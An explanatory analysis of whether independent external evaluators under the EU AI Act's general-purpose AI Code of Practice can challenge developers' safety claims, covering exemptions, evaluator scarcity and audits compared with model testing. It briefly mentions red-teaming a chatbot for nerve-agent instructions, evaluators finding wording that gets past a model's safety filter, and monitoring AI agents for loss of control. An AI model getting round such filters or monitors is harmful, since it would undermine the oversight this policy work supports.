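# Independent external evaluators in the EU general-purpose AI code: can they challenge developers' safety claims?

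## The EU code, outside evaluators and the idea of a challenge function

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages since then, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Part of it covers general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents, and places extra duties on the companies that develop the most capable ones. Those companies can meet the extra duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter agrees, with two exceptions, to have independent outsiders test its model for severe risks before release.

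An outsider can test a model, however, without being in a position to dispute the developer's conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. US bank supervisors call this stronger role "effective challenge", and the people in a bank who carry it out form its challenge function. It is an open question whether outside evaluators can play that role under the Code.

### The models and the duties

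The extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The definition appears alongside Article 55 of the Act in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, an online copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The impact is significant either because the model reaches many users or because it could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

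A model can enter this class in two ways, according to *Article 51*, as reproduced on the compliance-training site RGPD. It may have high-impact capabilities, as measured with suitable tools and benchmarks, or the Commission may decide that it is equivalent to a model that does, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Training that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer) creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities. A developer can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3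 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models in the class, all since overtaken by stronger ones.

The number of developers this covers is not fully settled. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the compute threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold. Every model that stays in the class adds to the demand for qualified outside evaluators.

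Article 55 requires developers of these models to do four things. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

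Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, so on its wording alone, a developer could do all the testing itself. The explicit commitment to outside testing comes from the Code, so the Code's legal standing matters.

### What a signature is worth

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for the few whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

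For companies that adhere to the Code, the European Commission committed in its *General FAQ* (2025) to focus its enforcement on monitoring that adherence. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. The Commission suggests that they do a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's, and it warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A gap analysis would reveal a missing outside evaluation, so the Code probably has some influence even on companies that haven't signed it.

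Until a European harmonised standard exists, signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find the demonstration inadequate. CSET overstated this benefit when it called it a "presumption of conformity", which Article 55(2) reserves for harmonised standards, the technical standards that European bodies adopt at the Commission's request. A signatory may also withdraw at any time. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories then choose whether to sign the new version.

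By September 2026, the Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta, which had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was not listed, nor were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. A signature does not show that a company has a model in the systemic-risk class, because companies without one may also sign the safety chapter.

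### The safety claim

Signatories to the safety chapter write two main documents. The first is a framework, the developer's general policy for assessing and limiting systemic risk. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer sets the tiers itself, but must do so in advance. Signatories must address four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

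The second document is the Model Report, which the developer gives to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report at once. The core of the report is a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the developer's safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. This justification is the safety claim an outside evaluator would have to challenge. The developer has to publish only a summary of the report, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

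A developer's safety claim usually depends on a series of steps. To conclude that its model poses an acceptable biological risk, for example, a developer imagines ways someone could misuse the model, tests how much the model helps with the difficult parts, estimates how often its safeguards would stop a determined user, and compares the result with its own risk tier. A mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong even if the other steps are sound. The developer may have imagined the wrong scenario, for instance, or tested the safeguards too leniently.

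### Effective challenge in banking

American bank supervisors faced a version of this problem long before general-purpose AI. Banks had come to depend on quantitative models to grant credit, value assets and estimate losses, and the people who built or used those models had reasons to view them favorably. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually cited by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its guiding principle is effective challenge, which it defines as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and produce appropriate changes. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

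Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the model's developers and when pay and company culture reward criticism. The supervisors were wary of relying on a model's users to challenge it, because users seldom contest results that favour them and may take good results as proof that the model is sound. Competence means having the technical skill to analyse the model and knowing the business it serves. Challengers also need influence to get problems fixed. This comes from explicit authority to challenge developers, standing in the organisation, and backing from senior management.

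Other points in the guidance also apply well to AI. Separate reporting lines can support independence, but the supervisors wanted independence "judged by actions and outcomes". As evidence of influence, they looked for a pattern of actual cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of what the reviewers found. If a review found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, or was to use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them.

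On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2, issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, effective challenge still calls for expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing and influence to effect change. But the agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, and they excluded generative and agentic AI from its scope as too new and fast-moving. The concept is therefore a standard borrowed from banking, and no bank supervisor currently applies it to the kind of model the Code covers.

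The Code does not use the term "challenge function". The nearest wording is in Measure 8.3, on risk culture, where one sign of a healthy culture is that a company allows "clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk". That measure concerns the people the company has made responsible for managing risk, whereas outside evaluators conduct model evaluations. The comparison with banking is also weak because a bank's challengers mostly work for the bank. They have a place in its hierarchy and a manager who can raise a complaint with senior staff. Outside evaluators have neither and would need some substitute.

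### Neighbouring kinds of review

People often use "audit", "red-teaming" and "independent evaluation" interchangeably. In the Code's sense, outside evaluation means testing of the model by a person or body that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for its management, and that reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. A biosecurity group that designs its own laboratory-planning tasks and runs them on an unreleased model would qualify, provided the developer neither owns nor directs the group.

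Signatories must allocate four responsibilities for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines these in detail. Assurance is a form of internal review and the closest match in the Code to the bank's challenge function. For example, a head of internal audit does assurance work by telling the board's risk committee that the company's testing process is too weak. Outside assurance providers may contribute, but nobody in that role has to test the model.

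Either insiders or outsiders can do red-teaming. For example, a team might try to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent. The Code's drafters listed red-teaming as one way of evaluating a model, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps human users.

A compliance audit checks conduct against a rule. If a company's framework calls for new tests each time training compute doubles, an auditor can confirm from the logs that the tests took place. The company would pass even if the tests were useless. When a company reviews its framework, Measure 1.3 of the Code requires it to assess both its *adherence* to the framework and the framework's *adequacy* for the risks. Bank supervisors make a similar distinction in SR 26-2, under which internal auditors generally check that model reviews are rigorous and follow policy, while others conduct the reviews.

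Certification is a formal finding that a product or organisation meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Its value depends on the standard used. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing AI risk management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow AI systems. Certification to these standards therefore provides little evidence about whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

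### The argument in four premises

The argument that outside evaluators can challenge a developer's safety claim, rather than only add to the evidence for it, depends on four premises.

1. The evaluator examines what determines the risk, including the safeguards and assumptions on which the claim rests.
2. The evaluator sees enough of the model and the surrounding evidence, for long enough, to find a serious flaw if there is one.
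3. The evaluator is competent to judge the claim and free to disagree with it.
4. The findings reach the people who decide on release, and those people have to answer them.

The third premise combines the bank supervisors' criteria of incentives and competence, and the fourth is their criterion of influence. The first two need to be stated separately because an outsider starts with so little information. A bank's own reviewers can normally read the documentation and question the in-house developer. But the agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology for a model it buys from a vendor. An outside evaluator of an AI model starts in roughly the same position.

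All four conditions have to be met, because strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. A skilled, independent team can do little with the wrong version of the model, and a team with full access cannot influence the launch decision if its report arrives afterwards. This standard is demanding, and an evaluation that falls short of it can still turn up useful facts that the developer, the AI Office or other researchers may act on later.

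An external evaluation that fails as a check on the developer can leave much the same paperwork as one that succeeds. A signatory's Model Report must cover the choice of evaluator, the access and resources the evaluator received, whether and how the evaluator's input informed the decision, and any available outside reports. Suppose the developer in the earlier example bases its biological-risk claim on a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The outside team might test the model's knowledge of biology but never attack the filter, or attack it with only three days for work that needs a month. It might soften its wording because it hopes for another contract. Or it might find a way through the filter, and the developer might note the finding and release the model unchanged. In each case, the developer can truthfully fill in every heading and attach a report.

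The AI Office has no settled standard of good risk assessment to check the file against, which makes this harder to catch. Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on managing frontier AI risk. But developers must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. They must also describe the outside evaluators' access, or arrange for the evaluators to describe it to the AI Office directly. A developer that allowed three days of testing therefore has to disclose this. An attentive official could infer from it that the second premise had failed, but would find it much harder to spot softened wording from the file.

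## The duty to use outside evaluators and its two exceptions

One sentence in Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires signatories to ensure that adequately qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model "in addition to internal model evaluations". Signatories are exempt if the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe, or if they looked for an evaluator and could not appoint one. A separate provision, Measure 3.5, gives outsiders access to models already on the market.

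### Before release

The words "in addition" mean that a developer can't skip its own tests because a respected outside group has run some, or substitute its own tests, however thorough, for an outsider's.

The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Developers have to analyse each one individually, and Appendix 3.5 calls for outside evaluation "with regards to the systemic risk" in question. Suppose a developer hires a biosecurity group to test how far its model could help someone make a pathogen. The developer still needs outside evaluations for cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, which every signatory must address, and for any other systemic risk the developer has identified. One organisation could cover several of these risks if it had expertise in each.

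Manipulation will probably be the hardest risk to cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's framework under the Code, describes its approach to this risk as exploratory. OpenAI thinks many manipulation risks are better handled by measures such as monitoring after release than by model evaluations beforehand. That may be a fair view of the science, but the Code lists manipulation alongside the other three risks and does not exempt it from outside evaluation.

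Outside testing is tied to the period before release because Appendix 3 governs the evaluations in a developer's full risk assessment, which the developer must complete before placing the model on the market. Developers also run lighter tests at set points during training, but those tests don't have to follow Appendix 3, so developers don't have to give outside evaluators access to the model at that stage. The Code also doesn't require outside testing before a company starts using a new model internally.

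The duty can apply again later. A developer must repeat the full assessment if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so a repeat assessment does not always require a new outside test.

The Code is less clear about what outside evaluators must test than about when they must be used. They conduct "model evaluations" under Appendix 3, which covers attacks on a model's safeguards as well as measurements of its abilities. The more a developer relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the evaluations must test it. But this requirement applies to the evaluations as a whole, and the Code does not divide the work between the developer's staff and outside evaluators. A developer could therefore leave all attacks on its filters to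 its own staff and still have a good argument that it had complied.

Appendix 3.5 gives outside evaluators no role in some parts of the safety claim. The developer chooses the scenarios, estimates the likely harm and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, all of which are separate steps under the Code. An evaluator may well comment on a badly chosen scenario, but the developer has no duty to ask for its opinion.

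Appendix 3.5 also bars the developer from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's express permission. Without this rule, a developer could collect the evaluator's questions and train its next model to handle them, which would make the test useless. Evaluators must have security procedures and agree to protect any confidential information they need. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, by the same standard that applies to its own teams.

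### After release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires its developer to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to it. They must have access to the version most capable with regard to the risk, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. If the models produce a chain of thought (the reasoning written before an answer), evaluators must be able to read it. The developer can provide access through an online interface, on its own premises or hardware, or by publishing the model's parameters.

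The developer appoints its evaluators before release, but after release evaluators apply, and the developer must publish its criteria for assessing applications. A university group that no company would have hired can therefore apply. The developer still chooses among the applicants, and it may set stricter criteria for the version without safeguards, but a rejected group can at least compare the decision with the published criteria.

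The developer also promises not to retaliate against evaluators for their tests or for publishing what they found, whether by legal means, such as suing them, or technical ones, such as closing their accounts. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

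That procedure must not let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. The Code allows a longer delay, with no maximum, if it is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The most serious findings are the most likely to qualify. If a team finds a reliable way to get weapons advice out of a model, the developer can argue that publication should wait until it has fixed the flaw.

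A developer can avoid external testing before release by showing that it failed to find an evaluator, but it cannot avoid giving this access that way. The results can lead the developer to update its Model Report, add safeguards or withdraw the model, but only after people have started using it.

### A similarly safe or safer model

A developer needs no outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a comparison of eight developers' practices, describes such a model as "already proven comparably safe". The code's test is easier to pass than this description suggests, because much of it depends on what the developer knows or can reasonably foresee.

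The developer begins by choosing a safe reference model. Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for it:

1. The model went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has since been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report delivered to the AI Office.
2. The developer has enough insight into the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.
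3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

The first condition allows a developer to use an older model as a reference even if no outsider had to test it and it has no Model Report. When the Code came out, its drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Each can serve as a reference for its own developer. Newer models now outperform all three, so the concession mainly helps with smaller or cheaper models that perform no better than the best models of mid-2025.

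The new model must then meet three conditions in Appendix 2.2:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on state-of-the-art "light-weight" benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
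3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

The invented scores below show how this works. Suppose that repeated runs of each test differ by about one point.

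| Invented test (score out of 100) | Reference model | Small update | Coding update | Large jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 70 | 70 | 71 | 84 |
| Solving problems in a biology laboratory | 40 | 41 | 40 | 58 |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 30 | 29 | 45 | 52 |

The small update passes the benchmark condition for both biological and cyber risk, but it could still fail the third condition. For example, if the developer had loosened the filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, the scores would stay the same while the risk went up. The coding update may be exempt for biological risk, but it needs an outside evaluation for cyber risk because its cyber score has risen by half. The large jump fails for both risks.

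The exception makes sense because qualified evaluators are scarce, and testing every minor revision of a model that they or others have already examined would waste their time. Its weakness is that the developer runs the benchmarks, so whether an outsider gets to run slower and deeper tests depends on the results of the developer's own quick ones.

Benchmarks can also mislead even when everyone acts in good faith. If the reference model already scores 97 out of 100 on a biology test, a far more capable model can score at most three points higher, so the two will look alike. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. The Code's second draft listed saturated benchmarks as an example of methods that are not state of the art. The final text omits the example but still requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should rule out saturated ones.

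The exemption also removes other duties. For a risk on which the model counts as similarly safe or safer, the developer need not give outsiders free access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its Model Report. It does not have to publish a summary of the report for a model with this status. It must still do its own risk assessment and send the report to the AI Office, with a justification of how both the reference model and the new model meet their conditions.

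A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence suggests that its risks were never acceptable. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference for any model that relied on it. If it can't, it must carry out everything it had skipped for that model, including the outside evaluation. That model can stay on the market in the meantime, unless the developer has other reasons to consider its risks unacceptable.

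### A chain of small increases

A developer could in principle use this exception repeatedly. Suppose its next model scores 43 on the biology test instead of 40. The developer calls the increase minor, finds no material increase in risk and releases the model without an outside evaluation. Because the developer has completed its own assessment of this model and sent a Model Report to the AI Office, the model can serve as the reference for the next one, which scores 46. After six such steps the score is 58, the same as after the large jump in the table, which would have required an outside evaluation immediately.

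No clause in the Code expressly forbids this. An exempt model can become a reference model, because the conditions in Appendix 2.1 do not include an outside evaluation. The glossary also treats these comparisons as between single model versions, so a developer can argue that only the latest step counts.

Several other provisions make such a chain harder to justify. Because of the safety margin, a cautious developer would hesitate to dismiss a three-point rise on a test where repeated runs differ by one point. The reference model also stops qualifying if anyone has reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable, and a large accumulated gain could provide those grounds. Finally, signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It would therefore be hard to defend a reading that let a model become much more dangerous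 in small steps without any external evaluation.

The developer's risk tiers provide another check, since they don't change when the reference model does, but this check is internal. If a tier begins at a score of 50, the developer must notice when a model in the chain reaches that score and apply the safeguards planned for that tier.

The AI Office is in the best position to detect a chain of exempt models, because it receives a justification for each one and can compare successive reports. Whether it does so depends on staffing and attention. Comparing each new model with the last one that an outsider evaluated, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would close the gap. The AI Office could recommend this in guidance without waiting for a revision of the Code.

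### A failed search

A developer may also go without an outside evaluation if it fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The Code's example of a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must also promptly notify any evaluators it identifies, so that they can prepare.

When the developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must account for the added uncertainty of having no outside evaluation. In practice this should mean a wider safety margin. Suppose that its tier for serious biological risk begins at a score of 50, the model scores 46, and the developer normally allows three points for error. With that margin, the model stays just below the tier. If the developer allows five points because no outsider has checked the result, the model could be in the tier, and the developer would have to treat it accordingly. But the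 Code doesn't say how much to widen the margin, so another developer that wanted to keep its model below the tier might add only half a point.

Another weakness of the clause is that it does not address searches that fail because of the developer's own terms. A developer could make a public call and appoint nobody because evaluators turned down a contract that offered too little time or restricted publication too tightly. Since Appendix 3.5 separately requires adequate access, time and resources, the AI Office could reasonably refuse to count a search on inadequate terms, but it would need to know what the developer had offered and why the candidates declined.

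Under Measure 7.4, if no independent external evaluator took part in the evaluations, the Model Report must justify how the developer met the conditions for one of the exceptions. If at least one did, the report must instead explain the choice of evaluator. A developer that hired an outside group for biological risk but found nobody for manipulation could read this literally and claim that it owed no justification for the missing external evaluation, because it did involve "at least one" evaluator. That reading fits badly with a duty that applies to each risk, and the AI Office can ask for the missing explanation, but the wording should be clearer.

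The justification may also arrive late. If the developer uses the 15-business-day extension for its full Model Report, the interim version must give the reasons for going ahead, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. It can omit the material required by Measure 7.4. The AI Office might therefore learn on the day of release that no outside evaluator was involved, then wait three weeks for a full explanation.

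### How many evaluators exist

The failed-search exception matters more if evaluators are hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers, reported in the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. It also noted that, without technical standards, assessors design their studies inconsistently. The forum's members have an interest in flexible rules, but the Code's drafters had also worried that the field was immature.

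The best recent figure comes from a workshop the AI Office held in July 2026 on what to require of outside evaluators. It chose participants through a public call, with criteria that included demonstrated experience in high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models and their systemic risks. It selected 20 organisations and 19 took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October. The Commission says more than 70 organisations took part in an earlier workshop, in December 2024, which it described as a starting point for work on model evaluations and risk management.

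Neither number is a count of evaluators who would qualify under Appendix 3.5. Some organisations at the workshops may lack the necessary security or independence, and some capable groups may not have applied. The figure of 20 still allows a rough comparison with demand. If ten developers (the midpoint of the drafters' estimate) each released two non-exempt models a year, and each model needed outside evaluation for four risks, there would be 80 evaluations a year, or four for each of the 20 organisations.

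The calculation assumes that every organisation can test for every risk and has staff free whenever a release is due, but a group that specialises in software agents can't do the work of a biosecurity laboratory. The shortage of evaluators is therefore likely to vary by risk, and a developer might have a sound excuse for not using one for some risks but not others.

The workshop does weaken any blanket claim that no qualified evaluators can be found. The AI Office now knows of 20 organisations with relevant experience, and it can ask a developer that reports a failed search which of them it approached. The Office is also developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which would give it and developers a clearer idea of who qualifies.

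### From the first draft to the final text

This part of the Code changed considerably between November 2024 and July 2025. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The experts could review the developer's own evidence, framework and safety report. The draft defined no exceptions, but it included the loose qualifier "as appropriate" and listed open questions about when outside testing was appropriate, who could do it and how to allow for the immaturity of the field.

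Some respondents wanted stricter requirements, and others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Developers worried that outside assessment would turn into prior approval, meaning they could not release a model until an outsider had agreed.

In the second draft, of December 2024, the drafters tried to answer both sides by specifying when the duty applied. A developer needed outside assessors for a risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. The assessors would conduct "relevant parts of risk assessment", a broader task than testing the model. To address the worry about prior approval, the drafters clarified that developers could disagree with the assessors' recommendations but had to say so in their Model Reports.

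The second draft also set numerical targets for access after release. Assessors were to get access within 30 days of a formal request and be free to publish after a 60-day notification period. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), issued in March, removed all such performance indicators. The final text limits publication delays to 30 business days, somewhat shorter than the earlier target, but sets no deadline for granting access.

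The exemption for similar models changed its name between the Code's third draft and the final version. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote a template to help developers draft their frameworks. The early version, METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, followed the third draft and had a section on "safely derived models". METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), updated that August after the final Code came out, used the heading "similarly safe or safer models". Under the final wording, the exemption depends on how the new model compares with the reference model, and the new model need not be derived from it.

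The final text is stricter than the second draft about when developers must use outside evaluators. Outside evaluation is now the default, and a developer must show that an exception applies to avoid it. A developer can no longer show that its model adds no risk by comparing it with just any model on the EU market. It must have detailed knowledge of the reference model, which for most developers will mean using one of their own.

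The final text, though, is a weaker basis for challenge in two ways. It narrows the external evaluators' task from parts of the risk assessment to model evaluations, and it drops the duty to record disagreements. Developers must now describe whether and how the evaluators' input informed their decision, but a single sentence saying that they considered the results could satisfy this. Under the second draft, if a developer had rejected the evaluators' recommendation to delay release, the AI Office would have read about it. Such a duty would have been a small burden on developers and left them free to release the model.

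### The dispute over mandatory testing

Industry groups continued to object during the drafting. They argued that the AI Act allows either internal or external testing, so the Code should make clear that outside assessment is voluntary. The second draft called for developers to give outsiders, on request, "non-restrictive" access and enough time, engineering support and computing power. The groups thought this went far beyond current practice. Developers at the time gave access to evaluators they had selected, under strict conditions.

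The legal point has some substance, because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators and Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The drafters relied on the same recital, which they interpreted as allowing them to specify when outside assessment was appropriate and when it was unnecessary.

The Code is voluntary, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A developer that dislikes Appendix 3.5 can decline to sign, but the gap analysis that the Commission suggests would still show that the external evaluation was missing. The Commission has also moved further from industry's reading since the drafting ended. In its account of the July workshop, it called outside evaluators "a key element" in assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and it linked their involvement to Article 55 as well as to the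 Code. The AI Office will probably ask developers that rely only on internal tests to explain why.

Civil society groups argued mainly on practical grounds. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed mandatory outside evaluation for some models because no developer is likely to have all the expertise that the risks call for, and because people will trust results more if they come from someone independent. The first reason would justify hiring outside specialists even if the developer controlled their work, so only the second requires independence and bears on whether an outsider can challenge a safety claim. Industry's argument from the wording of the Act does not address either reason.

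### Use of the exceptions so far

No developer appears to have announced that it used either exception to release a model without outside evaluation. Among public documents, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest, but it mentions similarly safe or safer models only as a reason not to update a Model Report after six months, and it does not name any model to which this applies. It also makes skipping an update slightly easier than the Code does. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially changed", whereas the Code allows a developer to skip one only if the model's capabilities, its tendencies, and the tools and settings available to it have not changed.

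OpenAI's public summary of its framework promises less on outside evaluation than the company accepted when it signed the Code. In the summary, OpenAI says it "may" seek input from external experts, and that this "may include independent third-party evaluators". Appendix 3.5 requires it to ensure that such evaluators test the model unless an exception applies. The summary does not replace that commitment, and the full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office could be more definite. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI's July statement on how it follows the Code, cites the outside experts in its red-teaming network and its work with the US and UK government institutes that test AI models. OpenAI does not mention an exception in either document.

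The lack of public reports is weak evidence that developers have not used the exceptions. A developer that uses one must justify it in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. The published summary need not include the justification, and a similarly safe or safer model needs no published summary. A developer could therefore use an exception properly without anyone outside the AI Office knowing.

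On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. From the answers and the Model Reports, the AI Office should be able to count how often developers have used each exception, and it could publish the totals without revealing anything confidential about a particular model.

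## Testing a model and auditing compliance: company frameworks and US state laws

Outsiders who check whether a developer kept the promises in its safety framework can reach the opposite verdict from outsiders who test its model, and both can be right. A developer can keep every promise and still release a dangerous model if the promises were weak, or break several and release a harmless one.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, outside evaluators test the model. The US laws and bills that involve outsiders mostly have them check the company's conduct, or only have the state check the outsiders' credentials. This difference bears on the first premise, that the evaluator examines what determines the risk.

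### Two invented developers

Alder, an invented company, has a short framework. Before each release, its staff ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. If the model answers fewer than 60 per cent correctly and two named managers sign the decision, Alder may release it with its ordinary filter for dangerous questions. An auditor checks the logs and finds that the staff tested the right version, the model scored 52 per cent and both managers signed, so Alder passes the audit.

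A biosecurity group then tests the same model. It asks 20 people with no training in biology to plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure that takes the same skills as a dangerous one. Seven of the ten people who use the model with a search tool produce a workable plan, compared with one of the ten who use only a web browser. The evaluators also need only two days to find wording that gets past the filter. These results cast serious doubt on Alder's claim that the model gives novices no meaningful help. The auditor made no error. It took Alder's framework as the standard, so it had no reason to notice that the framework tests recall of facts when the danger lies in planning.

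Birch, also invented, has a much stricter framework. At most ten employees may have the means to copy the model's parameters. A person must read every alert from the system that monitors Birch's own AI agents within a day of the alert, and staff must repeat the biology tests after any large change in training. Outside evaluators test the finished model with its refusals removed and find that it helps novices no more than a browser does, which supports Birch's claim about biological misuse. But Birch fails its audit because the auditor finds that 45 employees could have copied the parameters, that a third of the alerts had gone unread, and that Birch's own biology tests date from an earlier version of the model.

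Birch's failures are more than paperwork errors. They don't undermine its conclusion about biological misuse, because the outside evaluators tested the finished model. But its case on loss of control probably relies on the monitoring, which does little good if nobody reads the alerts. Evaluators could not have discovered that problem by questioning the model.

An auditor can therefore also contradict a safety claim, wherever the claim depends on what the company does. But an auditor who only checks compliance has no reason to ask whether Alder's 60 per cent threshold was sensible. Who sets the standard matters more than whether a law or framework calls the review an audit or an evaluation. If a law required Alder to test planning skills with state-of-the-art methods, the auditor would have to judge whether 200 multiple-choice questions met that description, and Alder would fail. Conversely,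 an evaluator who agrees to rerun Alder's 200 questions learns little more than an auditor who only checks compliance.

### What the companies' frameworks promise

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all mention outside evaluators in their frameworks, but in loose terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research group GovAI, quotes the relevant clauses. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for tests of a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) by Anthropic's staff and by external parties "as appropriate". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also provides for external evaluations "as appropriate". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with third parties "when available and feasible".

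OpenAI's wording is slightly more definite, because an outsider can at least ask whether an evaluator was available. "Feasible" is vaguer, and a company might say testing wasn't feasible because its launch date left no time for it. "As appropriate" gives an auditor almost nothing to check. Suppose Alder's auditor visited a company with that clause after it had released a model that no outsider had tested. The company could say it hadn't considered an outside test appropriate, and the auditor would probably have to record full compliance.

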